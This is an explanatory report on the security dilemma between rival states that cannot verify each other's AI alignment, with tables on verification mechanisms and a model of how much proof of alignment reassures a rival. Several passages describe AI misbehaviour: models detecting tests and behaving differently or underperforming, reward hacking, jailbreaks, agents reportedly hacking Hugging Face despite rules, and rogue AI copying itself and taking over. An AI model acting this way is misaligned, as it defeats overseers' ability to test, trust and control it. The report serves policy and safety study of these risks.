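# The security dilemma between states that cannot verify each other's AI alignment

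## What a security dilemma is, and what it means for a state's AI to be aligned

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make another state less safe, so both may end up worse off even though neither wanted conflict. International relations scholars use the idea to explain arms races, and some wars, between governments that would each have accepted the status quo. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have begun to treat powerful AI as a source of national strength, much as they once treated battleships and missiles.

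Suppose two rival states have each built AI systems that are better than any human expert at weapons research, hacking and military planning. Both states' systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what the people controlling them intend, and neither government plans to attack. Each government knows all this about itself but can confirm none of it about the other. Its planners therefore have to consider that the rival might be lying, might be wrong about whether its systems are aligned, or might have a different leader in three years. So they build more data centres, hide their progress and look for ways to disable the rival's systems. To the rival, this looks much like preparation for an attack. Would aligning the systems on both sides be enough to prevent such a contest, and if not, what else would the two states need to be able to check about each other?

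The question matters in late 2026 for two reasons. First, AI coding agents, which write and test software on their own, now play a crucial role in building the next AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this as a possible early stage of a feedback loop that could make one country's lead grow very fast. Second, developers do not reliably control their own systems. The paper points to AI systems that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them, and its evidence includes two August 2026 reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A foreign official who hears of that incident learns that an American laboratory once failed to control its systems, but very little about whether it could control them today.

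### How precaution breeds alarm

The German scholar John Herz named the security dilemma. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes a world newly split into two blocs and armed with atomic bombs, but treats this as the extreme case of a very old problem. Wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority to organise them, each has reason to worry that another will attack, dominate or annihilate it. A group that wants to escape the power of others must gather power of its own. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and since nobody ever feels entirely secure, the gathering of power has no natural stopping point. Herz called this a vicious circle, and in his account it can arise even if no group intends harm.

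Scholars call the absence of any authority above states "anarchy", which in this sense does not imply disorder. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), explains why anarchy matters so much by comparing states to householders. A householder who is afraid of burglars can put bars on the windows or move to a better neighbourhood, and only burglars have reason to mind. States seldom have such harmless options. Britain, for example, needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British wanted it for. When Germany began to build a large navy before the First World War, British ministers called it an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thought they were half right, but had overlooked that German trade and colonies were at Britain's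 mercy in any quarrel, as the Germans knew well.

Uncertainty about a rival's present and future intentions also contributes to the dilemma. Leaders may misjudge what a rival wants now. But Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, pointed out that the problem would remain even if they judged it perfectly, because a government that is certain of its rival's peaceful intentions today cannot rule out that they will change, and cannot guarantee its own future conduct either. New leaders come to power and new opportunities appear, so proof of good intentions, if it existed, would be valid only for a time.

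The security dilemma gets worse faster when leaders do not understand that they are in it. In his 1978 article Jervis described two linked failures of empathy. A government assumes that its rival knows its arms are purely defensive, and it concludes that a rival who arms in response must have aggressive plans. His example is an exchange from the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be a sign of aggressive plans. By the 1970s, American opinion had shifted enough that 36 per cent of military officers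 thought Soviet motives were primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had argued over whether Moscow wanted the whole world or only more of it.

How far a state can ignore a possible threat depends on how much a mistake would harm it. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was secure on its island and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not, because by then it would already be in grave danger. Austrian statesmen claimed a right to interfere in their neighbours' internal affairs, which their British counterparts rejected. Jervis concluded that the dilemma was acute for Austria and mild for Britain. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that very rapid AI progress could give one state a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it disarm or dictate to its rivals. A government that believes this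 could happen is in Austria's position, even if oceans separate it from its rivals.

### Four worlds

According to Jervis, two further conditions determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether attack is easier than defence, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. This covers both money (does a dollar of defence offset a dollar of attacking forces?), which mostly affects arms races, and timing (with the forces already in place, is it better to strike first or to wait?), which affects what happens in a crisis.

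The other condition is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Forts are of little use for invading a neighbour, and so is a railway built to a different gauge from the neighbour's, a precaution Russia took. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns are more suspicious. Many cases are unclear. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they can only be used against planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the distinction depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Jervis would not go that far, and his argument only requires the distinction to hold in some cases.

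Together the two conditions give four possible worlds:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both states may still find enough security |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and arming gives warning of it | Doubly stable |

When attack is easier than defence and offensive and defensive arms look alike, a peaceful government buys the same weapons as an aggressor and has the same reason to use them first, so its neighbours cannot infer its motives from its behaviour. If the arms look alike but defence is easier, a new weapon adds more to its owner's security than it takes from the rival's. The rival can restore its position with a smaller purchase, and the arms race tends to slow. Jervis thought that most of history had been like this.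 If offensive and defensive arms can be told apart, a peaceful state can show its intentions by not buying offensive ones, and its neighbours get some warning if its intentions change. That warning may be worth little, though, if attack is so much easier that even a peaceful state would rather strike first than risk defeat.

Europe's leaders before 1914 believed they lived in the doubly dangerous world, because quick victories in the wars of the 1860s and 1870s had convinced them that whoever moved first would win. This mistaken belief drove them to war. Trenches and machine guns had in fact given the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argued that if the leaders had understood the technology, they would have found themselves in the doubly stable world.

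The experts whom Rendall and colleagues review disagree about whether AI favours attack. Some warn that advanced AI could help states design new biological weapons, or locate the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence rests. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even against an AI far cleverer than people. It seems clearer that offensive AI is hard to tell from defensive AI. AI can strengthen a country's computer security and is also a potent tool for breaking into someone else's, and the same general-purpose system may be good at both. An inspector who knew that a rival had such a system would still not know what the rival meant to do with it. That places AI in the upper row of the table for now. The column depends on whether AI favours attack, and 1914 is a reason to worry about what governments will assume.

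### When the rival really is aggressive

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides would be content with safety, but sometimes one of them is not. Jervis stressed that a government too alert to the security dilemma may treat an aggressor as though it were merely frightened. British leaders of the 1930s had learned from the First World War that needless hostility causes wars. They believed that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. Their policy would have suited a Germany of that kind, but it helped bring about a war that devastated Europe.

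A 2017 course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, describes the two possibilities, drawing on an earlier book by Jervis. In the spiral model, a state punishes or threatens its rival to make it behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, and the first state decides that it was too gentle and threatens harder. In the deterrence model, a state errs by making concessions, and its rival concludes that threats work and makes more of them. When the conceding state finally sets a limit, the rival does not believe it, goes too far and starts a war. The spiral model calls for conciliation and the deterrence model for firmness, so a government that picks the wrong model makes things worse.

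The handout offers some tests for choosing between firmness and concessions. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, since it will read any concession as weakness. Concessions are less risky when the rival's claims are legitimate and the rival is weak. They are dangerous when they add to the rival's power, because the rival may then be able to take what it previously could not. Selling a rival the computer chips used to train AI seems a fairly clear example, since even a sale meant as a friendly gesture increases what the rival can build.

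A rival's conduct rarely shows whether it is an aggressor, which is the most important test, because the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. Jervis observed in 2001 that if behaviour alone gave the answer, states would presumably notice when they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. Even historians with access to the archives still disagree about the origins of the First World War.

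Correcting every misjudgement would not always help, either. In 2018 lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer uses "spiral model" only for conflicts fuelled by misperception, and treats spirals that come from security competition itself as a separate, tragic kind. Jervis calls a severe case of the tragic kind a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides would give up any hope of expansion in return for safety, but technology, or fear that the other's power is growing dangerously, makes safety unattainable. Even full mutual understanding would not resolve the dilemma. Two states with fast-improving AI could plausibly face one.

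Theorists differ on how common each situation is. Defensive realists, who follow Kenneth Waltz in holding that states chiefly want to survive, expect many conflicts to arise between states that seek only security, and they think favourable conditions can ease the dilemma. Offensive realists, the best known of whom is John Mearsheimer, hold that a state can never be sure of another's intentions and so will take an advantage over its rivals whenever it can. On this view, a rival is unlikely to be content, and trying to reassure it is nearly always a gamble. Offensive realists also doubt that anyone can usefully sort weapons into offensive and defensive. Charles Glaser, a defensive realist, answers that analysts should instead compare how each side fares when both have a weapon with how it fares when neither does.

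### What "aligned" promises, and three separate doubts

In this report, an AI system is aligned if it reliably does what those who control it intend, whether or not their intentions are good for anyone else. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and a system that meets this demand counts as aligned under this definition.

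Even this narrow kind of alignment is hard to achieve. Designers may give a system an objective that differs from what they want, and the system may pursue that objective. Developers also train systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards output that looks right. The reward is only a proxy for what the trainers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Training shows what a system does, but largely not why. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training and could lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. Current systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes act differently as a result. So a government may sincerely believe that its AI is aligned and be wrong.

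A badly misaligned AI system may cause loss of control, in which it pursues ends its controllers did not intend and cannot stop. The state that built the system would be among the victims. Verification means checking a rival's claim with evidence that does not depend on trusting the rival. A government's own report that its systems are safe does not qualify, since the government supplies both the claim and the evidence. Jervis thought that inspection could ease the dilemma considerably where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. He thought that even perfect inspection could not rule out later aggression, though it could calm immediate worries and give warning.

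A state may be unsure what its rival's AI can do, whether the people running it control it, and what they will order it to do. An inspector would need to investigate all three. People often group these questions under the word "trust", but evidence about one may be of little use in answering the others.

States in earlier arms rivalries were also unsure of each other's capabilities, but AI makes this uncertainty worse. Analysts can count planes and missiles. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count, and that current measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments may look at the same evidence, disagree about who is ahead, and both enter a confrontation expecting to win.

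Doubt about control is newer, because missiles can malfunction but do not pursue goals. The nearest precedent is probably the soldier who will not obey. Jervis argued that armies that would fight badly, or not at all, in a war of conquest do not threaten their neighbours, and he gave citizen militias as one example. A perfectly aligned AI would have no such reluctance. Proof that it obeys its government would remove a rival's fear that it might act outside that government's control, but would also confirm that it will carry out any order, including an order to attack.

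That leaves doubt about what orders the AI will be given, which is the uncertainty Herz and Jervis described. No test of the AI can remove this doubt, because a test might show that the AI is obedient but not who will be giving it orders in five years.

In a crisis, it is hard to tell whether a rival is hostile or has lost control of its AI. If one state's AI agents broke into another's government networks, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in the injured state would have to decide whether somebody had ordered it. If somebody had, the right response under the deterrence model would be a firm one. If the agents had escaped their controllers, both governments would have the same problem, and retaliation might turn an accident into a conflict that neither wanted. The rival would call the break-in an accident in either case.

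## What one state can and cannot check about another's AI

Even if both governments let the other's inspectors in, which they may well refuse to do for reasons discussed later, the inspectors could answer only some of the important questions. They have methods for checking buildings, chips and computer files, some of which are ready to use. These could help establish whether the rival has large computing sites, what it uses them for, and which AI model it is running. The methods become inadequate at roughly the point where the questions turn to alignment. Inspectors would then need to know how the model behaves in tests, how it would behave outside them, whose orders it follows, and whether any of these answers will still hold after the rival trains it further.

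Two long studies have examined the options. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed earlier proposals, talked to experts and rated dozens of mechanisms. They assumed a government willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the rules, and they wanted mechanisms that would ideally make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. A "high" rating means they knew of no major technological obstacle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some invention, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year.

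| What the inspectors want to know | Method | Rating | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the sites and chips are | Satellite photographs; inspectors who count chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Where the chips are | Chips that answer timed signals | High | 2–4 years |
| What the chips are doing | A secure processor sealed in beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Which model is running | Matching digital fingerprints | Medium | 1–4 years |
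| What the model would do outside tests | Mathematical proof that it stays within safety limits | Medium | 3–15 years |
| Which orders it would refuse | Training it on principles that both states accept | Medium | "1–100?" years |
| What its owners are up to | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Where all its copies are | Keeping the weights inside a monitored site | Medium | 1–5 years |

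These estimates by Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. The "1–100?" entry hardly fits their own definition of "medium" and probably means that nobody knows.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They interviewed 18 specialists and looked for ways to defeat each verification mechanism. In their scheme, a state declares its large AI sites and what it does with them. Inspectors then have to confirm that the chips did the declared work, that this work obeys the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the state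 has no other chips. To cheat, a state needs to fool the inspectors on only one of these points.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each meant to cover all four points on its own: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. States could introduce the layers that depend on people soonest, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. Until researchers solve a long list of open problems, a determined government could probably get round the security features, taps and sensors.

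### Finding the sites and the chips

Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction. Infrared images may reveal one in operation, because chips that run day and night keep the building at a nearly constant temperature. A photograph is unlikely to show whether the building holds AI chips or ordinary servers, but a very large site is hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used for AI when they wrote, draw about 130 megawatts.

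A state could, however, divide those chips among many sites. Developers have been getting better at distributed training, which spreads a single training run over distant sites. With 5,000 chips at each of 20 sites, each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. The world already has some 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart argue that a government set on cheating could afford to split the chips up even if doing so added 30 per cent to the cost.

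The two researchers therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for the buildings that house them. Fewer than 20 plants make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could register every chip as it leaves the plant, visit data centres to check that a random sample is where the owner claims, and put cameras on the doors. But millions of AI chips were already in use, and the researchers knew of no central register of them. A state that had put some aside before signing an agreement would start with a hidden stock.

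Chips could also help verify their own location. A server in a known place sends a signal, and the time the chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted that key could make another machine answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would protect the key from a government with physical access to the hardware.

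### What the chips are doing

A rival that knows a site exists still knows fairly little about its use, because the same chips can train a new and more powerful model or run an existing one for customers, which engineers call inference. One way to find out is to audit the owner's records. The owner logs every job, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of the work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all of the chips' available time, too little is left for a secret training run. The audit requires rival governments to trust the same computers with code and models that may be among their closest secrets. A cheating owner may also be able to fake records of work that never took place, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem.

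Measuring power use and data traffic from outside would be less intrusive but, according to Scher and Thiergart, easy to fool. They suggest that running a training job 20 per cent slower might be enough to make it look like inference. They consider restricting the connections between chips more promising. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas a model that answers questions in writing needs little more than the text going in and out. Inspectors could permit fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Each group could still serve customers, but it could not efficiently join a large training run.

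Limiting data connections at AI sites would require only small changes to existing equipment, along with cameras and physical inspection. Inspectors would not need to see the code. The limit might rule out services that handle images or video, and a training method that needed less data exchange could defeat it. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), still includes it. The parties would accept continuous inspection at declared sites, where the limit would help inspectors distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training.

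More recent work also considers rules on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes a proposal for inspectors to check training on monitored chips for new methods and forbidden kinds of data, such as AI-written text if a treaty limited its use. A state could still develop better algorithms and train models with them in small secret data centres, but it could not openly use those algorithms on monitored chips, which under most plausible rules would include those at all the largest sites. This limit seems valuable, though less so as small sites become able to do more.

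### Which model is running

Before inspectors test a rival's model, they have to know that it is the one the rival uses. A model consists mainly of its weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training, and the code that runs them. A computer can reduce both to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters either. A chip can compute the hash inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware that runs only approved programs, and sign it with the chip's secret key. Inspectors can then compare the hash from the test with the hash from everyday use without seeing the weights.

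Scher and Thiergart regard this as solved in principle. When they wrote, Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since tried some of the technology in confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy software developer OpenMined.

Those trials took place between friendly parties, and Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about how well the hardware would work between unfriendly governments. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost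 $120 billion.

Even if the fingerprints match, the rival may keep a second, better model somewhere else. Intelligence agencies might infer its existence from unexpected economic or military results, but Scher and Thiergart warn that two of the most important uses of advanced AI, cyber operations and further AI research, could be hard to detect.

### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

Once inspectors have the right model, they can start to examine its alignment. Tests are best at showing what a model can do, because solving a problem demonstrates the ability to solve it. They are worse at showing what it cannot do, since a model may fail because the testers asked in the wrong way, because the developer arranged for it to underperform, or because it underperformed of its own accord. Alignment depends on what a model tends to do when it has a choice, and Scher and Thiergart conclude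 that current tests cannot assess this.

The more likely a misaligned model is to pass a test, the less a pass should reassure a rival. Suppose the rival thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass a certain test 99 times out of 100. If a misaligned model would pass only 20 times out of 100, a pass should raise the rival's confidence in alignment from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent. But a misaligned model that detects the test and behaves well during it might pass 90 times out of 100, in which case a pass should raise the rival's confidence only to about 52 per cent. Further tests of the same type would add little, since a model that detected one would probably detect the others.

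Models can recognise tests, as Rendall and colleagues noted. Since 2025, some developers have reported in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests, that models' outputs mentioned a suspicion of being tested. These developers have conceded that this makes good results harder to interpret. An aligned model may notice a test as easily as a misaligned one, so the suspicion proves nothing about a model's aims. But the testers have then seen how the model acts when it suspects a test, and a rival state wants to know how it acts otherwise.

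Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or watch the model at its ordinary work. These methods should help them check its everyday conduct, but they help less with the situations a rival fears most, such as a wartime order to disable the rival's missiles, because nobody can stage these for real.

An honest developer wants tests of its AI to find problems, but a state may hope that a rival's tests of its AI find none. Baker and colleagues point out that if inspectors examined only a rival's public AI products, a dishonest owner might recognise the inspectors from their questions or internet addresses and tamper with the results. The inspectors would also miss any AI the rival kept for itself.

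Publishing a model's weights would let other governments test it more thoroughly, but it would not prove that the model is aligned. They could run the model on their own machines as often as they liked, train it further and study its inner workings. This would remove the worry about tampering during the test, and Scher and Thiergart agree that effective testing may require this much access. But nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights with any confidence, and the model might still recognise that it was being tested. Publication also would not prove that the state's military command centres use the same weights, or that the version there has not been given extra training, different instructions or access to weapons.

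Some researchers hope to go beyond testing by having developers prove mathematically that a system stays within safety limits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is 3 to 15 years away. They also describe an "evaluations bot", an AI that the two states would build together. It would have full access to a rival's model, examine it at length, and report only its verdict to avoid leaking secrets.

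Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that when AI checks AI, the checker may share the blind spots of the system it is checking and so give people false confidence. Their model of the economy is theoretical and they did not measure this effect, but the concern is especially relevant to AI inspectors that two rival states would both rely on. An AI able to judge a very powerful model would probably have to be powerful itself, and both states would first need some way of knowing that it was aligned.

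### Orders and later versions

An aligned model follows somebody's orders, and the rival will want to know whose. This is largely a question about people, so inspectors would question staff and protect those who report violations. Baker and colleagues note that large projects involve many potential witnesses: OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Keeping that many people quiet is difficult. But the number could fall as AI does more of the work of building AI, and giving orders to a finished model takes far fewer people than building it.

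The two states might instead agree on orders that their models must refuse. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that will not carry out a military first strike. Inspectors could repeat parts of the training to confirm that the owner had really tried to teach the model this rule, but this would not show whether the training had worked. Users can still get current models to break their rules with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks, and a government that had changed its mind about the agreement could do the same. Scher and Thiergart think that current systems could become robust against this within a few years, but that making much more advanced systems robust may be as hard as alignment in general.

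The inspectors' findings apply only to the version they examined. Developers can change a model's behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training that is usually far shorter than the original training. A new fingerprint would reveal that the weights had changed, and a secure record of every revision could also show that the new version was made from the approved one with only limited changes. Inspectors would still have to start testing again, because the record would not show how those changes affect the model's behaviour.

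Fine-tuning may also be too small to notice. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to detect work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They acknowledge that retraining or running a single copy of a powerful model could use so little power that it falls within a power meter's margin of error, and might require only a handful of accomplices. They think chip security features and data taps might be precise enough to keep track of every copy, but these layers also have some of the hardest engineering problems left to solve.

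In the model proposed by Catalini and colleagues, alignment decays when AI systems outgrow the human attention available to oversee them, unless institutions keep strengthening that oversight. If they are right, no certificate of alignment could remain valid indefinitely, even when the owner acted in good faith throughout.

### The owner may not know either

A rival can be uncertain about a state's AI for two different reasons. One is that the state knows its AI is aligned but lacks proof that a suspicious foreigner would accept. Such a state would have followed the model from the beginning of training and could reliably tell what it would do in situations that no test can reproduce. It would still need to show that its evidence is genuine and complete, preferably without handing over the model. Secure chips, signed records and computers that both sides trust would all help, and a government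 could get most of these with enough money and time.

A state may not know whether its own AI is aligned. Its model may have passed every test, and its engineers may be hopeful, but nobody in the country can say whether the model would still behave well in a war. Such a state has no proof to offer others, and even inspectors with full access and unlimited time would learn only that the state did not know either.

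Scher and Thiergart distinguish between making tests secure, so that inspectors examine the right model and nobody steals anything, and making them effective. Security is mostly a set of narrow technical problems, while effectiveness will take long scientific work. Progress on security would greatly help the state that knows whether its own AI is aligned, but would do almost nothing for the state that doesn't know.

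In late 2026, AI developers seem closer to not knowing whether their own systems are aligned than to knowing. OpenAI had far better access to the agents that broke into Hugging Face than any foreign inspector could expect, but this did not prevent the break-in. One incident at one company cannot show whether the same is true of every system.

A state that knows its AI is aligned and one that only believes it look alike from outside, because both claim alignment and both may be sincere. Governments can therefore easily ask for the wrong remedy, such as ever more intrusive inspections of a rival that doesn't know whether its own AI is aligned. If neither side knows, they share a scientific problem, and joint research on testing would help both. If one side does know, its method might be the most useful thing it could share. If the method worked on any model, the rival could do the checking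 itself, on a model whose fingerprint it had confirmed. A method that relied on having observed all of the training would be much harder to share.

### Checking for restraint instead

Since alignment is so hard to verify, the two states might do better to verify that neither is building the most dangerous systems at all. Katzke and Futerman (2024) believe this is feasible for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that a project to build it would need huge data centres, whose construction rivals could observe with the satellites they already have. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add to the evidence.

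Katzke and Futerman support this with research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Arms control has the best prospects when inspectors can easily tell the two uses apart and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would stand out from most civilian AI work and because no economy can depend on something that does not exist yet. They also think inspection would not have to be perfect, because each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

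Such an agreement is attractive because inspectors could limit themselves to the easier checks. They would look for buildings, chips and large training runs, and would not need to predict how an unfamiliar AI might behave in a war. It also would not matter whether the owner understood its AI, because the agreement would concern what the owner had built.

A state could cheat by splitting an AI project across hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state that had the chips could probably conceal a cluster of 5,000. But a state that relied on 20 such sites would have to conceal all of them. If each had a 10 per cent chance of discovery, and the chances were independent, inspectors would find at least one about 88 per cent of the time. The true figure could be well below that, because a disguise that worked for one site would tend to work for the rest, and because spotting a building is easier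 than recognising what is inside it. Still, each additional site needs more deliveries, builders and technicians, so more people could reveal the project.

Efficiency gains are the greater threat to this plan. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which the work chips do per unit of power grows about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, after three years about five sites could do the work of the original 20 on the same power per site, even before better algorithms reduced the computing the project needed. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that distributed training or improved algorithms could make their proposal harder to carry out. Baker and colleagues go further and argue that preventing any given level of AI capability indefinitely is probably not viable. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare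 defences before those capabilities spread. Limits on chip manufacturing could give governments more time, but would have considerable drawbacks.

A superintelligence project may also not stand out as clearly as Katzke and Futerman suggest. Companies already use the largest data centres to train general-purpose models for sale, and the early stages of a superintelligence project could look very similar. An agreement to rule out such projects would probably have to restrict commercial training too. The 2025 draft treaty therefore prohibits large-scale training for any purpose, while allowing existing services to continue. Such a ban is easier to verify, but both states would have to give up training large new models that they could sell.

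An agreement would also have to come before superintelligent AI is developed, because Scher and Thiergart expect that most of their mechanisms would fail against it. Such an AI might find new ways to make advanced chips outside the supply chain that inspectors are watching, or break the cryptography that protects their records. A state that secretly developed one could then probably keep it hidden.

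## Why an aligned AI can still threaten a rival

If a state could prove to its rival that its AI was aligned, the rival would know that the AI does what its owners intend, but would still have to guess what they intend. A powerful AI that obeys a hostile government may be no less threatening than one that obeys nobody. If so, two states could each prove that their AI is aligned and still feel threatened by each other.

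### Danger with control and without it

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a state builds a very powerful AI and loses control of it, the AI endangers the state's rivals as well.
2. If the state keeps control, it gains power that it could use against them.
3. The rivals cannot tell whether the state has control, or what it would do with the power.
4. Its lead therefore alarms them either way.

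The best-known version is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival loses control of it or keeps control, so states will sabotage such projects rather than wait to find out which happens. This is harsher than the four lines above, because it treats a rival's control of a very powerful AI as a threat to survival whatever the rival plans to do, and so it hardly needs the premise about ignorance. The milder version in those four lines allows that a state might have the power and never use it. Without that possibility, nothing a state learned about its rival could reassure it.

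An AI that escaped its owners in one country could endanger another. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a rogue AI as a new kind of attacker, one that defence planners have overlooked because they think about human enemies. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a rogue AI to North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. An AI that had copied itself into data centres around the world could steal on a larger scale, and a government it robbed would have no capital city to threaten in return.

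Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of power that an AI's owners might gain if they keep control of it. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, suddenly wreck a rival's power grid and water supply by cyberattack, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove even the protection of nuclear retaliation, and is roughly what this report calls a decisive advantage. A rival has good reason to fear subnuclear dominance too, so doubts that AI could ever defeat nuclear deterrence weaken the argument but don't refute it.

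Owners can use an AI against a rival only if it does what they want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses the resulting dilemma for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is better than people at virtually all mental work. A misaligned AGI may take over, but the people who control an aligned one may use it to take over themselves.

A small group of people will probably control an aligned AI. People who run AI projects tend to like power, and they prefer their own values to an average of everybody's. Training an AI to follow instructions is also probably easier than training it to care about all of humanity, and arguably safer, because owners who notice a mistake can tell an obedient AI to stop. Developers would therefore have a defensible technical reason to choose the design that gives them the most power. If they succeed,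 several powerful AIs will each obey particular people. Any of those people could order an AI to hide, improve itself and take over, and the first to do so might win.

The last step of this argument has a problem. If one surprise attack could defeat all other AIs, the first owner could presumably have used it to stop anyone else from building one. If the attack was too hard for the first owner, it may be too hard for the others as well. One answer is that the attack would be possible but would kill many people, so the first owner might hesitate until someone less scrupulous caught up. A handful of governments might also manage to live with one another's AIs for some time, as the nine nuclear powers have so far lived with one another's weapons, so the argument is more worrying the more owners there are.

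### How much proof of alignment would be worth

A rival's fear has two parts, and proof of alignment removes only one of them. Let *m* be the chance, in the rival's estimation, that the AI is misaligned, and *h* the chance that its owners would use it against the rival if it is aligned. Misalignment and deliberate use by the owners are separate routes to harm, so the rival's estimate of the danger is

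*m* + (1 − *m*) × *h*.

If the rival puts *m* at 0.1 and *h* at 0.2, its estimate of the danger is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. There may be no danger, because the AI may be aligned and its owners peaceful, but the rival has to plan with its estimate. The table compares this rival with one that worries more about the technology and less about the government.

| | Distrusts the government | Distrusts the technology |
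|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is misaligned | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of hostile use if it is aligned | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| **Estimated danger** | **0.28** | **0.43** |
| Danger after proof of alignment | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Danger after proof of peaceful intentions | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Proof of alignment would remove nearly all of a rival's fear if the rival distrusts the technology, but less than a third if it distrusts the government. Such proof reassures a rival more than proof of peaceful intentions if *m* is greater than *h*, and less if *h* is greater. Verifying alignment should therefore help most between states that are on fairly good terms and use methods that nobody fully understands, and least between enemies with mature technology. If the rival agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that control of a very powerful AI is itself a mortal threat, then *h* is effectively 1 and proof of alignment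 would not reassure it.

Actual tests would fall well short of proof. An aligned model passes each of the two tests from the previous section 99 times out of 100. If a misaligned model would pass 20 times out of 100, a pass should lower the estimate of the rival that distrusts the technology from 0.43 to about 0.16, but if a misaligned model would pass 90 times out of 100, the estimate falls only to about 0.41. This rival could gain the most from verification, and it also loses the most when tests are weak.

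Proof of alignment could even increase a rival's fear. A government that is unsure whether its own AI will obey may not dare to use it in a war, but may become bolder once it has proof. In the first column, the rival would be more afraid than before if the proof raised the chance of hostile use from 0.2 to anything above 0.28.

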